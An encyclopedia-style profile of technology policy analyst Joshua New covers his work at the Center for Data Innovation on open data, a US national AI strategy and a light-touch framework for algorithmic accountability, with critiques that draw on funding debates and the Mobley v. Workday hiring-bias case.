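# Joshua New: a career in AI and data policy, from the Center for Data Innovation to IBM

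## Who is Joshua New, and how did he enter technology policy?

Joshua New is an American technology policy specialist who works on government rules for data and artificial intelligence (AI). He spent about five years at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank on data and AI policy, first as a policy analyst and then as a senior policy analyst. He later worked on policy at IBM. He is best known for a 2018 report with Daniel Castro, the Center's director, on how governments should hold organisations that use algorithms accountable. He is not the computer scientist of the same name at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

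| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| American University, two degrees | Before he joined the Center; his biographies give no year |
| Center for Data Innovation, policy analyst and later senior policy analyst | From October 2014 at the latest until about November 2019 or after (both ends inferred from bylines) |
| IBM, technology policy executive and senior fellow of the IBM Policy Lab | After the Center |

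### Education and arrival at the Center

New holds two degrees from American University in Washington, one in public communication and one in communication, legal institutions, economics and government (C.L.E.G.). C.L.E.G. students take courses in all four fields, so they learn much of what a think-tank analyst needs to know, including how courts and legislatures work, how economists weigh a policy and how to put a case to the public.

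Joshua New finished both his degrees before he joined the Center for Data Innovation, and his background was in government affairs, policy and communication, according to the Center's short staff biography, *Joshua New*. Neither that biography nor the matching page, also titled *Joshua New*, from the Center's parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists an earlier employer.

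In TheBridge's *Joshua New*, an undated questionnaire for a network of people in technology and politics, New named writing as the skill that had carried over from earlier work, and said he was surprised by how many people further along in their careers lacked it. He advised his younger self to learn to code. He was spending much of his time on AI at the time, and described the job as explaining away "hype and fear mongering" so that policymakers could focus on real issues. He also wanted innovators to address the public's fears instead of waiting for them to pass.

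New probably started at the Center for Data Innovation in the autumn of 2014, judging by his bylines in its archive. The earliest known one is on a commentary about a business conference, dated 17 October 2014. He published two more commentaries within four weeks, then a first joint report with Castro on 4 December. His first interview for "5 Q's", the Center's weekly series of conversations with people who work with data, followed four days later. His colleague Travis Korte had written nearly all of those interviews that autumn, but in January and February 2015 New wrote more of them than anyone else, according to the Center's series list. This looks like a new member of staff taking over duties, though he could have spent some earlier months on unsigned work.

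The promotion is harder to date because both staff biographies give only his final title, senior policy analyst. TheBridge's profile gives the same title in the present tense, and the image at the top of the page has 14 January 2019 in its file name. This is weak evidence that he held the senior post by about then, since the image could be older or newer than the profile.

The best evidence of when New left the Center is the last entry in ITIF's *Publications* list for him, a report on data and the opioid epidemic dated 18 November 2019. He may have left a little before that date or well after it, since reports sometimes come out after their authors have left and analysts can go months without a byline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joshua New*, an undated speaker biography, places him at IBM and lists the senior post at the Center as his previous job.

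### What the Center is and what it argues for

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit, nonpartisan institute for science and technology policy, and led it for two decades. In its stated principles, ITIF holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that economic and technology policy should aim to raise income per head through growth, not redistribution. It believes public policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It also wants the state to pay for research and skills and to adopt new technology itself, so it is not libertarian. It counts parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, a large federal spending law, among its successes.

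The Center for Data Innovation applies this outlook to data. ITIF's *New Policy Research Center to Focus on Data Innovation* (2013) announced the Center on 15 July, with Castro as director and the aim of developing policies that "maximize the potential benefits of data". Castro said at the time that governments needed "data literate" policymakers, and that the Center would explain data to officials and government to the data industry. A European programme in Brussels followed in November 2015 (ITIF, 2015). The Center now has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center* page.

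The Center had taken its position before New's first known byline. In January 2014 it advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. In *Comments to the FTC on the Internet of Things*, Castro (2014) asked for flexible rules, fewer barriers to sharing data and fewer privacy notices for consumers. He also wanted people to have access to their own data. His most consequential request was for regulators to police companies' use of data rather than its collection.

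New's earliest commentary follows this pattern. In *All Businesses Stand to Benefit from Big Data*, New (2014) reported on a conference where FTC commissioner Julie Brill spoke about consumer trust and privacy, and an IBM Research vice president described the company's Watson system. He described Brill's concerns fairly in one sentence, then closed by urging policymakers to build on the economic promise of data "instead of dwelling on unsubstantiated fears".

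Castro still makes similar arguments. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), he addressed warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone. He agreed that AI carries real risks and called for investment in testing, monitoring and security. But he found no clear empirical basis for the claim of an imminent existential threat, and he opposed slowing development. Two months later, in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), he urged Congress to choose a coalition for faster adoption over one that would constrain the pace of AI.

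### The work of a policy analyst

Analysts at the Center write for people who make or influence rules. Their longest publications are research reports, which usually end in recommendations to Congress or to agencies. They also file comments with US agencies, which often invite public responses when preparing a rule or strategy. Think tanks use these comments to get their proposals to the officials doing the drafting. New filed comments with the FTC and the White House budget office, among others. He also wrote opinion pieces for outlets such as *Fortune* and *The Hill*, and took part in panel discussions at the Center's report launches.

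Some of the job is advocacy rather than research. A press release under New's byline, *Center for Data Innovation and 82 Other Organizations Urge Congressional Action*, announced a joint appeal to Congress to act on a bill about open government data. The Center had taken a side on the bill and was recruiting allies for it. Amazon Web Services, IBM and Oracle were among those that signed the appeal.

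### Daniel Castro

Castro, New's director and most frequent co-author, came to policy from information security and had more technical training than New. ITIF's *Daniel Castro* lists a bachelor's degree in foreign service from Georgetown University and a master's in information security technology and management from Carnegie Mellon University. He built training simulations at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, then audited the computer security of federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office, which examines government spending and performance for Congress. He joined ITIF in 2007 (ITIF, 2025) and rose to vice president. In 2015 the US commerce secretary appointed him to an advisory council on data.

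On 4 May 2026, Castro succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF. It is unclear whether he still runs the Center. The announcement by ITIF (2026) lists the directorship among his past posts, but his profile on the same website, which includes work from November 2026, describes him as the Center's current director.

### Who pays, and whether it matters

The Center is part of ITIF, and both are funded by corporations, foundations and individuals. US law does not require a charity of this type to publish its donors, but ITIF names those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without amounts. The current list, in ITIF's *Our Supporters*, has 61 entries. Five are foundations, one is anonymous, and the other 55 are companies and trade associations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. IBM is not on the list. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology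 and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a grant of $100,000 over two years for general support.

Critics argue that this money shapes the work. A writer for Gizmodo Australia went to an ITIF event about excessive pessimism in technology journalism and then looked up the tax forms. From tax years 2011 to 2014, four trade groups for cable, wireless, information technology and film together gave ITIF about $828,000. The writer also pointed out that ITIF's positions matched those of its donors. For example, the cable association had fought city-run broadband networks, and ITIF had published a report against the people campaigning for them. The same article cites a 2007 *New York Times* report that IBM, New's later employer, had once been a donor.

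A later Gizmodo article, *Here’s Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks*, covered a letter in which 13 groups, including ITIF, asked a House committee to reject two antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology platforms. The letter did not mention that ITIF's listed supporters included Amazon, Facebook and Google, all of which the bills would have restricted.

ITIF's spokesperson told the first writer that no supporter provided more than a single-digit share of the budget. The spokesperson compared the organisation to a newsroom with a firewall between advertising and editorial, and said, "Contributors have no say in our policy analysis or editorial process."

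The two articles show an overlap of interests, but neither documents a case in which a donor changed a conclusion, and companies may give to people who already agree with them. The point about single-digit shares addresses only the influence of individual donors, while the critics make a broader charge. Fifty companies that each pay one or two per cent can cover most of a budget, and many of them want the same thing on questions such as privacy law. The organisation can know which conclusions would lose it support without any company giving it instructions. Although the funding does not show that a claim in New's writing is wrong, it is a reason to check the evidence behind it.

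### Precaution and the light touch

Much of what the Center publishes concerns a dispute over who should carry the burden of proof for new technologies. Under the precautionary principle, people who want to introduce an innovation must show that it is safe before anyone may use it. Under light-touch regulation, they need no general permission in advance. Instead, lawmakers write rules against specific harms in specific sectors, and regulators enforce them mainly after harm has occurred.

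Suppose a company wants to sell a wristband that records the wearer's heart rate. A precautionary regulator would ask for evidence before the first sale that the data will be safe from misuse, and might forbid the company to collect it until the company provides that evidence. A light-touch regulator would allow the sales and step in if, for example, an employer unlawfully used the readings to decide whom to dismiss. Castro recommended the light-touch approach when he advised the FTC to regulate the use of data rather than its collection.

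Both approaches lead to mistakes. Precaution delays or blocks useful products, and the loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an unsold device would have helped. Under the light touch, some people get hurt before anything is done. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm, tracing its cause and being able to fix it, which is hard when a leaked medical record can't be made private again or a job applicant never learns that software rejected the application.

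So the choice should depend on how bad a technology's harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly it would come to light, and how much people lose by waiting. ITIF's belief that innovation is almost always good creates a general presumption in favour of going ahead, and someone who shares it will demand strong evidence of harm before accepting a restriction. The Gizmodo Australia writer, by contrast, held that the industry had to show it had made efforts to protect privacy. People who disagree about that starting point can read the same facts about a product and favour opposite policies.

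In their first report together, *10 Policy Principles for Unlocking the Potential of the Internet of Things*, Castro and New (2014) rejected both an approach that would "impose precautionary regulations" and one that would "leave it completely up to the market". They wanted government to act, but they leaned away from precaution. They complained that policy discussion had been largely negative and too focused on limiting the "supposed risks" of connected devices, and they offered their principles as a way to get the most economic and social benefit from them.

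## What did he work on at the Center for Data Innovation?

### Open data

New's 2017 appeal to Congress concerned the OPEN Government Data Act, short for Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary. Under the bill, federal agencies would have to publish their data as open data, which anyone may use without restriction, with open licences and in computer-readable formats that no company owns. Each agency would also keep an inventory of its data and post the public part on Data.gov, the government's data website. Agencies could still withhold anything that freedom of information law exempts.

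The government had followed an open data policy since 2013, but a later president could have dropped it. The policy had also worked poorly. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted in *OPEN Government Data Act* (2017), its report on the bill, that most of the data released under Obama-era policies was already available elsewhere, and that some of it was in proprietary formats. The committee also described two agencies that inspected the same laboratories, perhaps unknowingly, because they didn't share data. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost only about $2 million over four years, since most of it would write existing policy into law.

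The Center and 82 other organisations signed the letter, which New (2017) posted in full as *Letter in Support of OPEN Government Data Act*. The signers included Experian, a credit bureau, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as well as library associations and the American Statistical Association. The letter's most practical argument was that a firm legal commitment would encourage businesses and charities to invest in tools that use government data. A company has little reason to build a product on data that may disappear after an election.

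This was the campaign's second attempt. The Center and almost 50 other organisations had backed an earlier version in 2016, which the Senate passed that December. FedScoop's *Why IBM, AWS, others care about open government data* reported that the House never acted on it. President Trump signed the act on 14 January 2019, according to ITIF's *Events & Presentations* page for New, and three weeks later the Center held an event on what should come next. It is hard to tell how much the Center's letter helped, because the Senate had passed a very similar bill before the Center sent the letter.

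### Connected devices and interviews

After the 2014 report on the Internet of Things, the Center began to argue that the United States needed a national strategy for connected devices. It proposed one in a 2015 report, and in September 2016 the House passed a resolution in favour of one. New published Castro's response in *Congress Just Got Serious About a National Strategy* (2016). Castro thought companies should lead the development of these devices but could not solve every problem alone. His model was the National Broadband Plan, which he credited with speeding up the spread of fast internet access. The resolution only expressed support for a strategy, so he asked the Obama administration and its successor to write one. New made much the same case for AI two years later.

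His interviews for "5 Q's" gave him regular contact with technical work. In January 2016 he spoke to Brenden Lake, a researcher at New York University whose algorithm could learn a handwritten character from a single example, while standard systems needed hundreds or thousands. In *5 Q's for Brenden Lake*, New asked him to explain the algorithm in plain terms and describe its practical uses. He also asked whether the press had oversimplified by implying that the system let computers learn as humans do. Lake answered that the algorithm worked only for handwritten characters, and that people could see structure in them that it missed.

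### The turn to AI

New's events at the Center show his subjects shifting toward AI. The four that ITIF lists for 2016 were about open data or the use of data in schools and in the fight against sexual assault. Four of the six it lists for 2018 and 2019 were about AI.

His writing on AI began earlier, with *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Castro and New, 2016), a July filing on the technology's benefits and challenges. In October he and Castro published *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI was already doing a great deal of good and that policymakers and the public vastly underrated it. They listed 70 real-world uses as evidence, in fields from farming to education, according to the press release from ITIF (2016).

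A catalogue like this can show that AI was widely used and that some uses were valuable, but it can't support the release's stronger claim that AI's impact was "overwhelmingly positive". Castro and New chose the 70 examples to illustrate benefits, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how many bad ones there were.

### The case for a national AI strategy

New (2018) was the sole author of *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a 50-page report published on 4 December 2018. It opens with a warning that the United States led the world in AI but might soon lose its lead. In 2016 the country attracted 66 per cent of global investment in AI, against China's 17 per cent. In 2017 China took 48 per cent of investment in AI startups and the United States 38 per cent.

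Those figures are not comparable, so they don't measure how far the American share fell in a year. New took the 2016 shares from the McKinsey Global Institute, which counted investment in AI generally, and the 2017 shares from the research firm CB Insights, which counted startups. The figures do show that Chinese startups were raising a lot of money. He also had other evidence of Chinese progress, including that China had six times as many AI and deep learning patents as the United States in 2017, though patent counts are a poor measure of quality.

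The economic argument is stronger because it would hold even without a rival. New listed several reasons why markets alone would produce too little AI:

- Companies spend too little on training and basic research, since a trained employee can leave for a competitor and others can use the findings.
- Potential users wait for someone else to take the risk of trying a new technology.
- Some benefits, such as fewer road deaths from self-driving cars, go to people who never pay the developer.
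- Organisations keep data to themselves even when all of them would gain from pooling it.

He thought the American habit of leaving AI to the market was a mistake, and called it "abdication". He also opposed centring AI policy on regulation, as he thought some European governments were doing. He wanted the state mainly to help companies and agencies develop and use AI, while avoiding China's error of backing the wrong firms.

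The report makes 40 recommendations. The best supported is about the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much university research. In 2017 the NSF spent $122 million on core AI research and could not afford another $174 million of proposals that it rated competitive or highly competitive. New asked Congress for at least $200 million more a year. He also wanted fellowships for at least 1,000 computer science students a year and more visas for skilled foreigners. In 2014 computer science postdocs earned a median of $55,000 at universities and $110,000 in the private sector. To slow the loss of academics to industry, New proposed five-year awards for up to 1,000 AI researchers who stayed at universities.

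Other proposals were more contentious. An NSF robotics programme funded only research that would assist workers. New wanted equal support for AI that would replace them, because he expected it to raise productivity more. He wanted the government to reject bans on lethal autonomous weapons. He also urged Congress not to copy the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, particularly its limits on collecting and reusing data. His approach to harm caused by algorithms was the same as in his accountability report with Castro from earlier that year.

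His proposals on data fit poorly with his own analysis. He argued that organisations have strong reasons not to share data. He then praised a French plan that could require companies to share some of it in the public interest, but said the United States should rely on cooperation instead. His answer was the data trust, an arrangement that sets out each party's rights over shared data. It could reassure a company that fears misuse, but it would do less to persuade one that profits from keeping rivals out.

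Lynne Parker, who led AI policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised the main objection at the launch. She said that the United States had an AI strategy, just not in a single document, and pointed to the government's 2016 plan for AI research and other federal work. New replied, according to his *Event Recap*, that policy was lacking in several areas, while China planned to dominate AI by 2030 and was catching up in research spending.

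Parker was right that a strategy does not need to be one document, and New had written that the way government created it "matters little". But the 2016 plan did not direct policy, funding or regulation, and this point from the report is a better reply to Parker than the one New gave on the day. A list of research priorities can't raise a visa cap or speed up military purchasing, which took an average of 91 months. New did not show that a single strategy would get these things done, since Congress could pass most of his proposals separately.

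Ten weeks later, on 11 February 2019, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative, which covered research, the workforce and international engagement. Castro initially responded that the administration would have to do more than "reprogram existing funds", according to ITIF (2019). In an article for *The Hill*, Castro and New (2019) called the order a welcome step that did not go far enough. They warned that unless the administration and Congress did more, the United States would struggle to compete with rivals that had more aggressive strategies.

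### Advice to federal agencies

In October 2018, New and Castro also wrote to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, as it updated the 2016 research plan. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) asked for more research funding, better benchmarks for AI systems, and research on how AI systems can work with one another.

The Center also wanted agencies to build public datasets of faces. Facial recognition often worked less well for women and minorities because developers had trained it mostly on white men. A company that paid for a more representative dataset would have little reason to share it with competitors, so the Center thought the government should build one. IBM had announced a face dataset that June, which the Center called encouraging but insufficient in its letter. The letter did not discuss whose faces the government would use or whether those people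 would agree to it, which is an obvious difficulty with the proposal.

In filings to the FTC in August 2018 and February 2019, the Center asked for penalties that rose with the harm done and the company's intent. In both, it also defended price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for the same product. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) argued that a company with market power will set a high price if it must charge everyone the same, but if it can vary its prices, it has a reason to offer discounts to people who would otherwise not buy. Poorer customers would gain if they were the most sensitive to price. The argument is weaker for necessities, where a poor customer with no other supplier may have to pay whatever the company asks.

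In a May 2019 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, the Center for Data Innovation (2019) argued that concerns about oversight had "stymied productive discussions about standards development" because policymakers were putting oversight ahead of technical understanding. The Center asked NIST to put technical understanding first. If a law requires courts to use transparent algorithms, for example, nobody can check compliance without an agreed definition of transparency and a way to measure it. The Center also wanted a stronger American presence in international standards bodies, partly because it feared that China would shape AI standards to favour its own companies.

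The point about measurement is sound, but the letter gave no example of a standard that the debate over oversight had delayed. It mentioned that the engineering association IEEE was already developing standards for transparency and privacy, which suggests that concern about oversight can also prompt technical work. The court example supports this too, since a legal duty gives people a reason to define transparency. Later that month New moderated a public discussion of AI standards that the Center held with NIST, and C-SPAN broadcast it (ITIF, 2019).

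In August 2019 the Center advised the White House budget office on which federal data and models to open up for AI research. ITIF's *Comments to OMB on Federal Data and Models for AI R&D* (2019) called on the office to set priorities according to demand. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, answered the same request together with more than two dozen legal scholars and technical experts. EPIC (2019) supported releasing data that did not identify anyone but warned strongly against using personal data.

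### The last reports

ITIF lists three more reports under New's name in the autumn of 2019. It doesn't name any co-authors, so how much of each he wrote is unclear. *The Promise of Data-Driven Drug Development*, from September, urged policymakers to speed up the use of data in finding new medicines. The report on opioids, from November, argued that the failure to use data well had led to many deaths.

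The October report, *A Policymaker's Guide to the "Techlash"*, was the most combative. It described growing hostility to large technology companies, and to new technology in general, as a threat to growth because that hostility built support for policies designed to hold innovation back. This combines two different attitudes, since someone can want stricter rules for a dominant company and still welcome new technology, including from its competitors.

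### What government later did

Several of New's recommendations became policy, though others had usually made them too. The strategy report recommended that Congress put open data into law. Six weeks later, after advocates had campaigned for nearly three years, Trump signed the OPEN Government Data Act.

The government released its updated AI research plan in June 2019. It kept most of the 2016 plan and added a strategy on partnerships between government and business. The Center welcomed the new plan. It had asked for new ways to share data between government and business, but public-private collaboration was among the most common themes in all the responses, according to a review in the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, NSCAI (2020).

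Whether the country got the national strategy New wanted depends on what counts as one. CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, a 2025 discussion at a Washington think tank, credits Trump with setting "the first national strategy" in February 2019, through the order that New and Castro had found too limited. The AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025 is closer to what New had proposed. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is a single 23-page document on how to win "the AI race".

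## How did New and Castro propose to regulate algorithms?

By 2018 a growing number of advocates and academics wanted new rules for software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, published on 21 May, New and Castro (2018) argued that most of the proposed rules would hold AI back and do little to protect anyone. They preferred light-touch enforcement of existing laws, with penalties based on how much harm an algorithm did and how careless the organisation using it had been. An ITIF press release named New, who was still a policy analyst, as the lead author.

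### Four approaches they rejected

The most popular proposal was to require organisations to provide algorithmic transparency (disclosing the code, the data or both) or explainability (telling people in terms they understand why a system reached a decision). EPIC wanted companies to publish the algorithms they used on big data. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, wanted the public to be able to inspect models that strongly affect people's lives, such as credit scoring models. Frank Pasquale, author of *The Black Box Society*, thought companies used trade secrecy to hide darker motives.

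New and Castro's best argument against disclosure is that it often reveals little. When Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what that part did. Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on the health data of 700,000 people. It predicted disease much better than other methods, but its developers did not know how it did so.

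Disclosure also has drawbacks, since competitors can copy published code and other people can exploit it. Website owners used to fill their pages with hidden text because they knew it would raise them in Google's results. New and Castro blamed this on Google's PageRank algorithm. PageRank actually scored pages by the links pointing to them, but people gamed links too, so the point holds. New and Castro answered Pasquale by arguing that companies lose money on inaccurate decisions and so have good reason to avoid them. They saw nothing sinister in refusing a loan to someone who was a bad credit risk.

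New and Castro argued against requiring algorithms to be explainable, on the grounds that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to interpret. They first said that there "can be" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but ended by calling a mandate for explainability "essentially a mandate to use less-effective AI". That conclusion is too strong, because requiring an explanation does not reduce accuracy where a simple model predicts as well as a complex one.

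New and Castro also objected that both mandates held algorithms to a standard that nobody applied to people. Employers don't have to publish notes on every résumé they reject, although some reject qualified applicants with African-American-sounding names. If a decision deserves an explanation, it deserves one whether a person or an algorithm made it, and a company could avoid a duty that covered only algorithms by using people instead. This is a good argument for regulating decisions rather than technologies, but the comparison with people leaves out scale, which the same report treats as a reason for closer scrutiny. A flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds of loan applications a week, far more than the handful a bad loan officer would.

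The second proposal was a single regulator for all algorithms. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, suggested a National Algorithm Safety Board that would audit, monitor and license them. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to keep algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, a strict form of the precautionary principle. New and Castro replied that harm in lending is very different from harm in medicine, so regulators need to know their sector. They added that a new agency would find it just as hard to hire technical experts as existing agencies did. The second objection is weaker because, if experts are scarce, one shared team may achieve more than a few people in each of a dozen agencies.

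New and Castro were less receptive to general ethical principles. A European advisory group had just proposed that autonomous systems should serve "the global social and environmental good". New and Castro said such statements left out who would decide what was good and how to weigh lost jobs against economic growth. They thought legislatures and courts should settle those questions, not AI researchers.

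Few people had openly proposed doing nothing, but the report rejects that as well. It describes three situations in which market pressure is not enough:

- The organisation using the algorithm does not bear the cost of its mistakes, which is common in government.
- The possible harm is severe, as with self-driving cars.
- The harm is hard to notice and breaks no law in an obvious way. For example, a jobs website might ignore race when it targets advertisements but use postcodes, which can stand in for race, and so show good jobs mostly to one group.

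### Accountability and its controls

New and Castro proposed algorithmic accountability in place of these four approaches. They defined it as the principle that an algorithmic system should have controls that let its operator verify that it works as intended, and find and correct harmful outcomes. They applied it only where an algorithm could do significant harm, which excludes cases like a dating app that will lose its users if it keeps arranging bad dates.

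| Purpose | Control | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the system works as intended | Transparency | The operator, or an outside auditor sworn to secrecy, reads the code. This suits simple, fixed systems, such as some risk scores used in sentencing. |
| | Explainability | The system gives reasons for its decisions. New and Castro would rarely trade accuracy for this. |
| | Confidence measures | The system reports how sure it is. If it is only 80 per cent sure that a payment is fraudulent, a bank can have a person check it. |
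| | Procedural regularity | The operator applies the same process to every case and judges it by its results. Cryptography can prove that the process was the same without revealing what it is. |
| Find and correct harm | Impact assessment | The operator studies likely effects before using the system and actual effects afterwards. |
| | Error analysis | The operator reviews mistakes and compares what the system did with what it was meant to do. |
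| | Bias testing | The operator measures when, where and why errors are systematic, including any that follow race or gender. |

New and Castro reject transparency and explainability as general mandates but include them here as tools an operator can choose for its own checks. The public gains no right to see anything. According to New's recap of the Center's launch panel on 22 May, Lauren Smith of the Future of Privacy Forum agreed that companies needed this flexibility because no simple checklist could keep them from doing harm.

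Both halves of the definition are necessary. Suppose an employer asks for software that finds people like its best current staff, most of whom are men. The software could work as intended and still turn away good female candidates, so the employer would also have to check the results.

### Why operators and not developers

New and Castro distinguished between the operators and developers of algorithms. Operators include a company that uses AI to vet job applications and a government agency that uses an algorithm to screen people at a border. Someone who only publishes an algorithm is a developer, and New and Castro thought regulators should leave developers alone. They reasoned that a biased algorithm hurts nobody until someone uses it, and compared this to the law letting people hold prejudices but forbidding them to hire on that basis. They also thought operators made the most important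 decisions about how an algorithm affects society.

New and Castro expected that penalizing operators would also push developers to improve, because operators would want products they could check and developers who didn't offer them would lose sales. This depends on buyers being able to tell which products are well tested, and a small employer may have neither the staff nor enough applicants to measure bias. The developer is often better able to find and fix faults, because it knows how it trained the model and can correct it for every customer at once.

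According to New, Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed at the launch that operators should answer for their algorithms, but thought developers should share responsibility for keeping them free of bias, since unnoticed prejudice and poor training data can enter a system during development.

### How enforcement would work

The report includes a flowchart for regulators. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software to sort job applications, and the software rejects far more women than equally qualified men. The regulator would go through these steps:

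1. **Did the chain break a law and do significant harm?** Sex discrimination in hiring is illegal, and losing a fair chance at a job is serious, so the regulator continues.
2. **Did the chain have controls to check that the software worked as intended?** If it had none, or only went through the motions, it faces a heavier penalty. If its controls were thorough, the regulator can probably rule out negligence and intent to harm.
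3. **Could the chain find and correct harmful outcomes?** If it never compared results for men and women, it acted irresponsibly and the penalty rises again. If it spotted the gap quickly and withdrew the software, it has a good defence.
4. **What sanction follows?** A chain that failed these tests could face the highest penalty appropriate to the harm. If it did everything anyone could reasonably expect, the regulator weighs the harm against the benefits of the algorithm and may impose no penalty at all.

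The scheme's main strength is that it rewards companies for testing their systems and keeping records before anything goes wrong, without making them ask permission. New and Castro took the final weighing of harms and benefits from a 1980 FTC policy on unfair business practices.

That last step is hard to defend in a case like this one, where the chain gets most of the benefit through cheaper recruitment and the rejected women bear the harm. The step also fits poorly with New and Castro's aim of applying existing law to algorithms as it applies to people, because their scheme gives good intentions more weight than the US doctrine of disparate impact does. Under that doctrine, employers can be liable for a practice that harms a protected group more than others, even if they meant no harm, unless they can show that the job requires it.

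New and Castro thought operators should deal with some harms even when they had broken no law. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and it was unclear whether the company was legally at fault. They suggested that regulators copy air-crash investigators, who publish safety recommendations even when they find that nobody broke a rule. An operator that ignored such recommendations would find it harder to show that it had acted responsibly.

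### Exceptions for courts and public agencies

New and Castro accepted stricter rules for algorithms in criminal justice because market pressure does little to correct courts. If a biased algorithm keeps someone in prison who should have had parole, the prisoner suffers and the court system loses almost nothing. They drew on Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who wanted all algorithms that influence judicial decisions to be open source so that anyone could inspect their code. New and Castro admitted that open code might not explain how advanced systems work, but thought the public interest still justified the requirement.

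They also supported mandatory impact assessments for public agencies that use algorithms in important decisions, such as who qualifies for welfare benefits. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the FTC, said at the launch that the report was right to treat public and private uses differently.

But the reason for the exception applies to some private decisions too. An employer with 300 applicants for one job loses little if its software wrongly rejects 20 good ones, as long as it still finds someone suitable. Nearly all the harm falls on the rejected applicants, much as it falls on the person denied release in the parole case. If the exception depends on who is harmed by mistakes, hiring should be treated more like court decisions than like dating apps.

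### Would the market reject biased hiring software?

New and Castro used hiring to show how well markets work. If a company discovered that its screening software was racially biased and told others, they wrote, "no other company would buy that software" because it would be inaccurate and buyers would fear a public backlash.

A company would first have to discover the bias, and the report's own example of the jobs website shows how hard that can be. New and Castro conceded that the public, regulators and even the operator might miss it, and that businesses had little profit motive to look. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about known bias and the other about undiscovered bias, but the market can punish only bias that people know about.

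A company that finds bias also has a reason to keep quiet, because an announcement could invite lawsuits from everyone it has rejected. Applicants are poorly placed to expose the problem themselves. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80 per cent of US employers used AI in hiring, yet there have been few lawsuits. Experts suggested that many applicants don't know when an employer is using AI.

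Biased software can be accurate by the measure a buyer would use. If a company trains it to predict which applicants its managers will choose, and the managers are prejudiced, the software can score very well by copying their choices.

Like other light-touch regulation, the enforcement scheme is weak against hidden bias, which regulators may never learn about. The prospect of a penalty gives companies some reason to test for bias, but a weak one if they expect nobody to find out. Requiring companies to test hiring software for bias and report the results would address this more directly. New and Castro left room for sector-specific standards, but the firm requirements they endorsed were for government.

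### The response from the Niskanen Center

Three days after the report came out, Alec Stapp of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, called it substantive and thoughtful in his review, *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?* (Stapp, 2018). He agreed that operators should carry the main liability. The praise came from an ally, as Niskanen's Ryan Hagemann had argued for accountability over transparency the year before, and New and Castro had quoted him.

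Stapp mainly criticized the flowchart for covering only what regulators should do after someone had been hurt. He wanted regulators and industry to think about good practice beforehand, and sketched a grid based on how complex an algorithm is and how important its decisions are. Unimportant decisions would need no new rules. For important decisions by complex algorithms, he thought regulators might need to mandate confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity or error analysis. That goes further than New and Castro, who did not want to make their standard compulsory for all algorithms. It would also help with hidden bias, because a company would have to look for errors before anyone complained.

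New repeated the argument in a TechCrunch article that July. According to ITIF's summary, he wrote that forcing companies to disclose source code and explain decisions would regulate the inner workings of algorithms instead of holding companies accountable for outcomes. The report's proposal is not only about outcomes, however, since two of its four steps involve examining a company's internal controls.

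### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is considering whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Workday sells human resources software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and says he was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

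Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, argued in a brief that Workday could plausibly be an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of its customers (EEOC, 2024).

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the last of these theories in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. Lin rejected the employment agency theory and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

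Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor can be held liable, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. New and Castro's framework has much the same gap. Regulators would examine the employers' controls, while the vendor, the only party that knew about the bias, would at worst lose sales.

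However, the ruling depends on employers having delegated hiring decisions to Workday, so it does not make a developer liable for merely publishing an algorithm. Workday both builds its tools and runs them for customers, so it doesn't fit neatly into New and Castro's division between developers and operators. They could call it an operator without giving up their principle, but they would then need a rule for dividing responsibility between Workday and the employer, since both would be operators.

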